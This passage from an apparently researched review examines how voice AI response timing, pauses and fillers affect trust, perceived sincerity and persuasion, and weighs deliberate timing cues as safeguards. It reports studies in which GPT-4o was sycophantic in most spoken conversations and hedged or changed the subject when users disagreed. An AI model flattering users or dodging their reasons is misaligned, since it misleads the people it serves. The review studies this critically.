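In the text version, the averages followed the prediction, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant. In the voice version, people believed quick answers more for both types of question, by an average of 2.3 percentage points, but that difference wasn't significant either. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test statistics, runs from about 1 point in favour of slow answers to about 6 points in favour of quick ones. A six-second wait is therefore unlikely to change belief greatly in this setting, but an effect of a few points remains possible.

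Delay may matter more when people can't judge the answer itself. Lavnikevich sorted the answers by how many participants believed them and looked at the middle third. In the text version, people believed 70.1% of quick answers to simple questions in this group and 61.4% of slow ones. For complex questions, they believed 64.1% of quick answers and 69.5% of slow ones. The voice version showed a similar difference for simple questions but none for complex ones. Lavnikevich made these comparisons after the main test had failed, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than a finding.

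Participants believed far too many answers at either speed, accepting 57% of the wrong ones in the text version and 62% in the voice version despite the warning. Most said they had relied on what they already knew, and many judged by plausibility when they didn't know the answer. The fluency and plausibility of the answers probably misled them more than the timing did.

This voice experiment comes closest to the choice designers of voice AI face, but about three quarters of the participants disagreed that it felt like a conversation. They also had to press a button before the 400 ms delay began, so the gap after their last word was longer. Because the two delays were so far apart, the results can't show whether belief changes between 400 ms and a second.

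### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Efendić and colleagues' participants thought a slow algorithm had worked harder, but they didn't think the extra effort had made it more accurate. Tan and colleagues' participants found a slow chatbot more thoughtful but didn't trust its information more. A delay can apparently make a machine seem more diligent without making its answers more credible. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues' paced chatbot increased affective trust in one of its two conversations but cognitive trust in neither.

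People's beliefs about the task probably explain part of the remaining difference. Forecasting sales looks like a calculation, which people expect a computer to do at once, whereas giving advice or writing a slogan seems to benefit from thought. Lavnikevich describes experiments by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people watched recordings or saw screenshots of ChatGPT recommending travel destinations. They preferred a 2-second wait to an 8-second one when the answer listed 4 destinations, but not when it listed 30.

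People also differ in the speed they expect. Lavnikevich cites an experiment by Wang and Lo (2025) in which people talked to a companion chatbot every day for five days. Participants aged 18 to 23 were more satisfied with instant replies, while those aged 56 to 81 were more comfortable with delays of 10 to 60 seconds. Expectations may also change as systems do. When a statistical algorithm took ten seconds in 2020, there was no obvious reason for the wait. Many chatbots now have a mode that reasons for longer, so their users have learned that a wait can mean a better answer, though they may not be as patient with a voice assistant.

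In *Designing for explanation-driven trust in Chatbots*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, Zhang varied both how long a chatbot took to reply and whether it explained itself. The delay had no significant effect on trust, but clear explanations increased it, especially when the replies were instant. If explanations help even when users don't have to wait, they must do more than give a reason for a delay.

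It may also matter whether people experience a delay or only read about it. Efendić and colleagues described the speed of each prediction in words or numbers, which made it hard to ignore. Lavnikevich suggests that the effort heuristic is weaker when people have to wait. That would fit the results in Lavnikevich's thesis, but Tan and colleagues' participants also waited and still credited slower answers with more thought.

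Comparing text with speech is also difficult because a voice can increase trust by itself. According to Lavnikevich, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) found that a language model seemed more human, and its information more accurate, with a voice than with text alone. That study came out two years before GPT-Live, so a voice could increase trust without the timing of a full-duplex system. Lavnikevich's participants also believed slightly more answers in the voice version (68.2%) than in the text version (64.7%), but different people used each version, so the voice may not be the cause.

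In all these experiments, people knew when they were dealing with a machine. Only Efendić and colleagues compared a machine with a person, and they found that delay had opposite effects on trust in the two. A telephone agent that callers took for a human might therefore gain credibility by pausing before a difficult answer, but lose credibility from the same pause once callers knew it was a machine. This is only a reasonable guess, because nobody in that study heard a voice.

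The evidence on reliance is no more consistent than the ratings. People preferred to bet on quick football predictions, followed good visual advice more when it was slow, and copied a chatbot's text equally often at every speed. The bettors chose between predictions with different times printed beside them, which probably made speed especially likely to affect their choice. A voice assistant's user normally hears one answer, with no faster or slower one to compare it with.

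### Sincerity

Few people would call a machine insincere for naming the wrong planet. Sincerity becomes relevant when a machine says it enjoyed a user's story, it doesn't keep recordings, or the product it recommends is the best one available. None of the experiments above asked people to judge statements of this kind.

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Ziano and Wang's sincerity experiments with a voice that listeners knew was a machine's. Lavnikevich's voice experiment comes closest. A five-second delay made human speakers seem less sincere in Ziano and Wang's recordings, while a six-second delay in Lavnikevich's experiment had no reliable effect on listeners' belief in the machine's answers. But Ziano and Wang measured perceived sincerity rather than belief, and listeners have little reason to suspect a machine of hiding its opinion on a factual question such as the length of a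 day on Saturn.

There are arguments both ways about what a proper test would find. People who don't believe a machine has private thoughts may not suspect a slow one of holding back the truth, as they would a slow human speaker. They also have a technical explanation for the silence. Lavnikevich describes a 2023 experiment by Matzinger and colleagues in which long pauses made speakers seem less knowledgeable and confident, but listeners sometimes attributed a non-native speaker's pauses to the difficulty of the language.

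But users know that a company can instruct its assistant to promote a product or avoid a subject, so a pause before "No, I'm not paid to recommend this" could still sound evasive. If the computers-as-social-actors account is right, people might also react to the pause before they think about its cause.

A good test would play everyone the same synthetic recordings, with silences of different lengths before compliments and denials, and tell half the listeners that the speaker was a person and half that it was a machine. If longer silences lowered trust only among listeners who were told the speaker was a person, people would be treating a machine's silence differently. If they lowered trust equally in both groups, telling users that a voice is artificial would not stop them from trusting a delayed answer less.

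### When a delay carries information

Whatever listeners infer, a long gap is weak evidence of insincerity even in people. In the earlier made-up example, the chance that a late answer was a lie rose from 10% to 18%, and only because lies came late twice as often as true answers (40% compared with 20%). Now suppose that 10% of a machine's answers are insincere, but that its delay depends only on network load, so 30% of its replies come late whatever they contain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a late answer is insincere:

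(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.03 / 0.30 = 10%

The delay doesn't change the chance of insincerity, however long it lasts. A person on a bad connection falls between these cases. If the connection randomly delays 30% of that person's replies, on top of their own hesitations, a long gap raises the chance of insincerity to only about 13%.

The same error can make a machine seem more trustworthy than it is. With the human figures, a prompt answer lowers the chance of insincerity from 10% to about 8%. A listener who applies this to a machine trusts it more because its server is fast. Tan and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake about effort. The experimenters' software delayed each answer to an assigned time, so a 9-second answer had received no more processing than a 2-second one.

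Delay is informative when a model spends the extra time reasoning. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, took about twice as long to start speaking at high reasoning effort as at its lowest setting, but answered far more test questions correctly. A user who switches to the slower setting has good reason to trust the answers more.

A model that chooses how long to reason will tend to spend more time on harder questions, so the slowest answers within one setting aren't necessarily the best. Suppose such a model answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. It gets 95% of the easy ones right however long it takes. It gets 70% of the hard ones right if it reasons for a long time and 40% if it doesn't. It reasons for a long time on 8 of the easy questions and 16 of the hard ones.

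| Answers | Number | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 24 | 18.8 | 78% |
| Quick | 76 | 70.0 | 92% |

In this example, a user would be right to double-check the slow answers first, even though the extra reasoning raised the model's accuracy on hard questions from 40% to 70%.

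## Does human-like timing make people easier to influence?

The worry about persuasive voice AI usually rests on three assumptions: human-like timing makes a machine seem more human, people trust a machine more when it seems human, and people change their minds more easily when they trust the speaker. Experiments on the first two gave mixed results. Even if both were true, timing would matter for persuasion only if the third were true as well.

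No published experiment seems to have varied only a machine's timing and then measured persuasion. The evidence on persuasion comes mainly from studies of typed conversations, which are the largest, and from a few studies of spoken ones that kept the machine's timing the same for everyone.

### What makes AI persuasive in text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues by text with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

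Each model received one of eight randomly chosen instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.60 points, the largest effect of the eight. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them, shifted opinions less than the basic instruction did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points.

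The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

Talking with a model by text was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Taking turns may be persuasive in itself, or the conversations may have been more persuasive because nine minutes allows much more argument than 200 words.

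Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about elections in three countries in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Their models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Scientific American reported that the chatbots were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding the AI's purpose.

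A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table gives the results in points out of 100.

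| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Rapport didn't give the humans an advantage. The persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or attentive questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

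### A machine that seemed more human but persuaded less

One condition of the 2026 study comes close to testing the last link directly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and sent them in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore created a restricted version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words.

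People rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it shifted their opinions by 4.2 points less and did no better than the coached debaters. They also felt less understood (by 6.8 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6.4). Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell the most, by nearly 12 points each. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

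The experiment shows that a machine can become more human-like and less persuasive at the same time. Seeming human may still have helped the restricted AI persuade people, with the loss of information outweighing the gain. The experiment can't separate these effects because it changed delay and length together. It also used text, and its delay was about 80 times the latency of a typical voice system, so the result may not apply to differences of less than a second.

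Fast replies might also persuade people without making them trust the machine. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect didn't fade faster than that of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, while the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

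Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If knowing that a machine wrote a message makes so little difference, a vague impression that a voice is human, based on its timing, probably makes little difference too.

The argument is weaker when a message depends on the speaker being human. A scam caller who pretends to be a relative in trouble will fail if the voice seems artificial, and long or oddly regular gaps could make it seem so. None of these experiments tested that kind of deception.

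### Opinions and actions

Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of text conversation. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, strategies that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (correlation 0.85), but this reported learning was not reliably linked to behaviour (−0.16). Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour, such as signing a petition.

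If information doesn't explain why people act, rapport might, and human-like timing could build rapport by making conversation smoother. There is little evidence for this. In the final experiment of their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had chatted with AI gave 14.7 pence more than people who had chatted with professional canvassers. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, which is also information, but about the effect of acting rather than the issue. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the facts or the rapport led them to give.

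### OpenAI's voice test

In August 2024, OpenAI published one of the first persuasion tests of a modern voice model in its system card for GPT-4o. More than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate seats listened to a recorded message or had a spoken conversation. The other voice was an AI's in some groups and a human's in others. OpenAI measured how much their party preferences shifted. The table gives the immediate effects as percentages.

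| Format | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded message | 6.08 | 7.82 |
| Conversation | 5.74 | 8.85 |

The AI's effect was 78% as large as the human effect in recordings and 65% as large in conversations. A week later, almost none of the AI's effect remained (−0.7% for recordings and 0.8% for conversations).

The comparison between conversations and recordings is more relevant to timing, because recordings involve no turn-taking. If GPT-4o's quick replies had made it much more persuasive, its conversations should have been more persuasive than its recordings. They were slightly less persuasive, while human conversations were more persuasive than human recordings. OpenAI gave no margins of error, so a modest benefit from conversation could have gone unnoticed.

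OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text. These ratings come from different experiments, so they don't show that voice is less persuasive. The text test measured opinions on particular political topics and compared the AI with articles by professional writers.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o was a turn-based voice model and later text models became much better at persuasion. No equivalent test exists for OpenAI's full-duplex system. Persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI assessed under its safety framework in 2024, but OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists only biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and reports no persuasion experiment.

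### Ten-minute spoken conversations

The most informative experiment on speech comes from Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate their view of feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"), before and after either a spoken conversation with GPT-4o or a short exercise without it. The conversations averaged just over ten minutes and about 16 turns.

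The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. The table shows how far opinions shifted in each AI condition compared with the control group. A negative number means a shift towards "not far enough".

| Condition | Shift on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|
| AI held that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| AI had no assigned position | −0.37 |
| AI held that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
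| No AI; participants recorded their own views (control) | – |

All three shifts were statistically significant, even though nobody had told the AI to persuade anyone. The instructions in the first and third conditions were only to maintain its position if it could. The shift in the condition without an assigned position suggests that GPT-4o leaned towards the feminist side by default.

The largest shift is about a tenth of the scale, close to the 8 to 11 points out of 100 that AI achieved in text. The topics and instructions differ too much for a proper comparison, but these results don't suggest that speech makes AI several times more persuasive.

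The content of the arguments seems to have mattered in speech as well. The AI introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It responded to the participant's own reasons in 85% of conversations when it argued the first position and 52% when it argued the second. When it argued the second position and the participant disagreed, it responded to their reasons only 24.5% of the time, and it often hedged or changed the subject. This fits the text studies, although convincing arguments for one side may have been harder to find.

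Frantzi and colleagues also examined sycophancy, which here means praising the user's views or softening disagreement until it no longer challenges them. Using a second AI model that they had checked against human judgements, they found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the condition. People rated sycophantic conversations 1.70 points more persuasive on a scale from 0 to 10. They also felt 1.90 points more positive afterwards and rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs. Yet sycophancy had no detectable link with how much their opinions changed (−0.05).

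If human-like timing works the same way, it will make a conversation feel more convincing without changing more minds, and users would be poor judges of its influence. Participants found the AI about equally persuasive in all three conditions, even though one condition shifted opinions more than twice as far as the others.

The finding on sycophancy is uncertain because the researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random, and only about 40 of the 452 AI conversations lacked it. The estimate is −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, so the true effect could be as large as two of the three shifts in the table.

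The experiment also had no text group and did not vary response latency, so it can't show what either voice or timing contributed. Participants could interrupt the AI, and Frantzi and colleagues call the set-up full-duplex. But it joined a language model to a separate speech synthesiser, so its timing was probably closer to that of older systems that chain separate models than to GPT-Live's.

### Voice compared with text

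A smaller experiment tested speech and text but did not compare them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 for four turns. Beliefs changed more than in a control group who discussed unrelated topics, both for the 24 people who spoke (p = 0.002) and for 32 people who typed (p < 0.001).

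Comparing those p-values can't establish that text works better, because a p-value depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the effect. The groups were also too small for a useful comparison. With 24 people in one and 32 in the other, a difference would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that would be a very large effect for a change of medium. The published totals imply that the control group had just nine people.

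The audio version's timing was hardly human-like. Participants exchanged recorded clips of up to 30 seconds and could read a transcript as they went. The result shows that AI can persuade people aloud, but it doesn't show that quick, natural turn-taking helps.

Frantzi and colleagues say that few studies directly compare voice and text agents. They cite one by Hilde Voorveld and colleagues (2025), which found that an agent's prosody (intonation, stress and rhythm) could make it seem more human and improve attitudes to a brand when it matched the structure of the message. This is some of the best evidence that human-like delivery can affect attitudes. However, the study concerns how an agent speaks during its turn, not how long it waits before replying, and attitudes to a brand are easier to change than political opinions.

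*Is Voice Really Persuasive?*, an earlier experiment by Carolin Ischen and colleagues (2022), found that people thought a text assistant was more human-like than a voice assistant. Those who found the assistant more human-like also had a better opinion of the brand it promoted. This supports a link between human-likeness and persuasion but contradicts the idea that a voice always makes a machine seem more human. Voice assistants in 2022 were much less natural than current ones, so people may no longer find text more human-like than voice.

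### Good listening and fluent speech

Two experiments on human persuasion also make a large effect of timing less likely. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite them as reasons to doubt that spoken conversation would differ much from text. Santoro and colleagues (2025) found that high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

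The listening result matters most for backchannels. If real attention from a person doesn't make arguments more persuasive, a machine's "mhmm" probably won't either. Poor timing could still make a system less persuasive, because people may get so annoyed by constant interruptions that they stop listening. Fixing poor timing might therefore make a system more persuasive, even if further improvements to good timing did not.

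Older research on speech better supports the idea that delivery matters. In *Speed of Speech and Persuasion* (1976), Norman Miller and colleagues found that listeners judged faster speakers more credible and agreed with them more. Bonnie Erickson and colleagues (1978) found that a witness who hesitated and hedged seemed less credible than one who spoke directly. Hesitations were only one part of that style, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

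Stephen Smith and David Shaffer (1991) found that rapid speech made people more likely to accept arguments they disagreed with but less likely to accept arguments they already favoured. They suggested that rapid speech leaves listeners less time to think, so they notice fewer faults in arguments they oppose and fewer strengths in arguments they favour.

These studies all concern how quickly and fluently human speakers talked during a turn. Reply delay is separate from speaking speed, since a machine can reply after 200 ms and then speak slowly, or wait two seconds and then talk fast. If users judge machines as they judge people, a voice's pace and fluency may matter more for persuasion than how long it waits to reply. Adding "um" to make the voice sound human could even make it less persuasive.

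### Whether faster turns deliver more facts

If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, speech should weaken its advantage, because people can skim a long written reply but have to wait for a spoken one to finish. Six typed replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, while the spoken conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment contained about 1,310 in total.

Shorter gaps give a voice AI slightly more time to talk, but this would barely increase persuasion. Suppose it replies 16 times in a ten-minute conversation and its latency falls from 1.2 seconds to 0.3. This saves 14.4 seconds, or 2.4% of the conversation. If it would otherwise have made 12 checkable claims, it now has time for about 0.3 more. If each extra claim adds 0.30 points, as found in text, persuasion would rise by about 0.09 points on a 100-point scale.

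Timing could have a larger effect by changing how long people are willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the long conversations in their experiments would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People may abandon a voice assistant that keeps interrupting them but chat for half an hour with one that doesn't. The smoother assistant would have more chances to influence them, even if each minute was no more persuasive. Researchers can't learn much about this from paid participants, who have a reason to keep talking. They exchanged as many messages with the AI that took 92 seconds to reply as with the one that replied at once.

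### Repeated use

The main evidence on regular use comes from a 28-day trial of ChatGPT in 2025, which Fang and colleagues describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Participants used it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different types of conversation topics. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), 2,539 people joined the trial and 981 completed it.

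The engaging and neutral voices both used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The engaging one was described in its instructions as "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and told to reflect the user's emotions, while the neutral one was told to be formal and efficient. Because the same system controlled when both voices spoke, a difference in their effects would come from personality and wording. A difference between voice and text could come from timing, but also from the sound of the voice or the effort of typing.

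At first, voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than text did, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. These results don't support the simple claim that a more human-like medium makes people more dependent. However, participants chose how much to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the heaviest users may have differed from the others from the start. More than 60% of those who joined also didn't finish, and they may have responded differently from those who did.

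The trial measured well-being and dependence rather than persuasion in the usual sense. A later paper on the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), comes closer to measuring persuasion. The researchers asked participants whether they would turn to AI or to a person in various situations, and found that emotional support from AI shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen to receive it. An assistant may therefore influence whom people want to talk to over time, without arguing for anything. The main analysis doesn't separate voice from text, so it is not evidence that timing contributed.

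OpenAI raised the possibility that a human-like voice could encourage attachment. In 2024, its testers sometimes spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in 2026, it published safety scores that covered emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the AI. On this measure, where higher is better, the older voice mode scored 0.88 and GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82.

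That drop is weak evidence that full-duplex conversation makes people more dependent. It was not statistically significant, and GPT-Live-1 did at least as well as the older system on a second set of tests with artificial prompts. OpenAI also built the first set from real requests that the older voice models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often problems occur in normal use. Most importantly, the test measures whether the model's replies are safe and does not follow users over time. It could therefore miss a model that gives acceptable replies but encourages attachment through the rhythm of the conversation.

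### How large an experiment would need to be

A small effect of timing on persuasion would be very hard to detect. As an invented example, if human-like timing raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust added 0.1 standard deviations to persuasion, then timing would raise persuasion by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations, assuming it works only through trust.

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups gives the number of people needed in each, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations:

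n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Detecting an effect of 0.03 requires about 17,400 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.2, which most psychologists would still call small, requires about 390. An experiment with 400 people per group could therefore rule out a fairly large effect of timing but would provide almost no information about an effect of 0.03.

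Researchers can use a smaller sample if they measure opinions before the conversation as well as after it, because people's starting opinions explain most of the differences in their final opinions. The required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between the two measurements. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the sample from 17,400 people to about 6,300. The correlation in Frantzi and colleagues' control group was 0.94, which would reduce the sample to about 2,000, but the correlation would probably be lower among people whose opinions a conversation had just changed.

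An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points on the feminism scale. That is smaller than the standard error of every comparison with the control group in that experiment, so even a study of 616 people would have almost no chance of detecting it. On a 100-point scale with a similar spread of opinions, the effect would be about 0.8 points. This is far less than the 10.60-point effect of fact-filled text conversations, but nearly twice the 0.43 points that AI gained from tailoring its arguments to each person.

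## Deliberate timing cues as a safeguard

A company or regulator might want voice AI to sound less like a person even without proof that human-like timing makes people easier to influence. A timing cue is a deliberate delay, rhythm or sound in a machine's replies that marks it as a machine or prompts the user to think. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine and giving them time to think are separate aims. A beep before each reply could remind a caller that the voice is a machine's without giving them time to reconsider a payment. Thirty seconds of silence before the payment would give them that time, but it may not mark the voice as a machine's, since a careful human bank clerk might pause there too.

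A reminder that a voice is artificial is most useful to people who don't already know. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Someone who answers a phone call may therefore need to be told, unlike someone who has just opened ChatGPT's voice feature. But knowing may not be enough. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic speech gives people a stronger impression of personhood than text, even when they know it is artificial.

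The table lists six cues that a voice AI could use.

| Cue | What the user hears | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum delay | A silence of at least a set length before every reply | Reminder, perhaps some time to think |
| Tone | A short beep before each reply | Reminder |
| No simulated fillers or breaths | Fluent speech, with no "um" or intake of breath | Reminder |
| Pause before consequential steps | A summary of the payment or decision, then a wait or a question | Time to think |
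| Spoken reminder | "You're talking to an AI", repeated at intervals | Reminder |
| User-set pace | Slower speech or longer gaps, on request | Time to think |

### A fixed minimum delay

If a system adds 1.2 seconds to each of 16 replies in a ten-minute call, the delays total 19.2 seconds, or about 3% of the call. A call made up of short questions and answers would be delayed more, since 60 replies would add 72 seconds.

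The delay may do more harm by disrupting the conversation's rhythm than by adding time. A system that now replies after 0.4 seconds would reply after 1.6, about eight times the typical human gap. Users who hear nothing for that long may think the machine missed what they said and start repeating it. If the system stops talking whenever the user speaks, it will break off just as its reply begins, and the wait will start again. Even on Zoom, where gaps were much shorter than 1.6 seconds, people switched speakers less often than in person.

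The delay would disrupt backchannels most, because an "mhmm" that comes 1.2 seconds late interrupts the user's next thought. Developers would have to exempt backchannels from the delay or remove them.

A minimum delay is milder than an added one, but it would leave many systems unchanged. A 1.2-second minimum would make Gemini 4 Live wait another 0.81 seconds, but the median system on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1.14 seconds, would wait only another 0.06. The delay will mark a voice as a machine's only for people who already associate slowness with machines. Others may take it for a bad connection or reluctance.

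No published experiment seems to have tested a fixed delay as a reminder. A delay of 1.2 seconds also gives people much less time to think than the waits of several seconds or more in the experiments on trust and reliance. Older research on computer use, which Tan and colleagues review, offers a better argument for a steady pace. People tend to match their tempo to the machine's, so very short waits rush them into errors, while moderate ones help them stay in control. Consistent waits also let people prepare their next action. It is unknown whether either effect carries over to conversation.

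### Tones and fillers

Unlike a delay, a tone adds no waiting time, because the system can play it while preparing the reply. But a beep already has other meanings on the telephone. A US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which referred to orders from the 1940s, allowed a telephone company to use a tone repeated at regular intervals to signal that it was recording a call. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, deleted the rule in 2017. Today, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a Pixel phone that is checking a call for signs of fraud beeps at the start and every few minutes so that the people on the call know the feature is on.

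A caller who hears an unexplained beep might think that someone is recording the call or that it is time to leave a message. A standard sound and some public explanation might prevent this confusion. The recording tone and Google's beep show that a repeated tone is practical, but not that listeners understand it or keep noticing it. Maslych and colleagues probably ran the closest test. Their processing sound had no significant effect on how people rated virtual characters, but they did not test whether it worked as a reminder.

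Removing simulated fillers and breaths takes away a misleading signal. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people with recordings like those used in vishing (telephone fraud). Most participants labelled six of the eight AI-generated clips as human. Several of those clips contained deliberate hesitations and breathing sounds, and participants treated such flaws as evidence of a person. One explained, "He faltered in the speech at least once." Participants often labelled voices that seemed too smooth as AI.

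This only weakly supports a ban on fake hesitation, because the clips also differed in other ways. In Jacka and colleagues' experiment, adding "um" did not by itself make a voice seem more human. Listeners could also mistake people for AI, as participants did with several monotone human speakers. A ban would make fluent speech seem even more like a sign of a machine, which would disadvantage people who speak that way.

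A ban would also need to distinguish fake hesitation from information about a real delay. An "um" before an answer the system has already prepared imitates a difficulty the system doesn't have. "I'm searching for that now" explains why the user is waiting, and without it the user might think the call had dropped.

### Pauses before consequential steps

Designers use the term positive friction for small, deliberate obstacles that slow people down for their own benefit. According to *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), earlier work has argued that such obstacles interrupt automatic behaviour and give people a moment to reflect. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) says they can also temper "hot-state" decisions, the kind people make when frightened or excited. A voice assistant might say, "You're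 about to send £2,000 to an account you haven't used before," then pause before asking the user to confirm.

The best-known test of an enforced wait is *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The analysis covered 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept an answer: they waited 30 seconds for the advice, made their own choice first, or had to click to see the advice. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

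| Outcome (%) | Advice at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64 | 48 | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8 | 27 | 49 |
| Chose correctly overall | 56 | 57 | 42 |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, which here means following wrong advice. But on questions where the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, and the figures combine them, so they don't show how well the 30-second wait worked on its own.

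Overall accuracy hardly changed either. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, the averages imply that when the advice was good, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, because slowing people down also led some of them to reject good advice. This 5-point loss is uncertain because the calculation uses rounded averages. If it is real, the designs raise accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 5 points when the AI is right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 / 24).

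Current systems are much more accurate than that on many questions, so a pause before every answer could make users' decisions slightly worse. Pauses are easier to justify when wrongly going ahead does far more harm than wrongly waiting. For example, sending someone's savings to a fraudster is much worse than delaying a legitimate transfer by a day. This is a good reason to save pauses for payments, medical choices and other steps that are hard to undo.

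*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, offers some support for that choice. It counted anything that slowed a user's progress as friction and found it in 49.7% of conversations. Topics where friction was both common and often productive made up 33.0% of all topics but 40.8% of consequential or high-stakes tasks, a modest concentration. Most of the friction did not start with the user, and nobody had added it as an experiment, so the figures can't show that a deliberate pause would help.

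What people do during a pause probably matters more than its length. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though users thought it was more helpful. Combining both kinds of question did not help further. People are evidently poor judges of which interruption protects them, so a company that picks the version its customers like best may pick one that protects them less.

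A spoken equivalent might be the question, "Who told you to make this payment?" *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) reports that conversations with several such moments of positive friction were longer but more successful. Researchers could test whether the question or the wait produces the benefit by using the design of *Who Thinks First?* (2026), which compares a writing assistant that unlocks when the user engages with the task to one that unlocks after a similar time whether or not the user has engaged.

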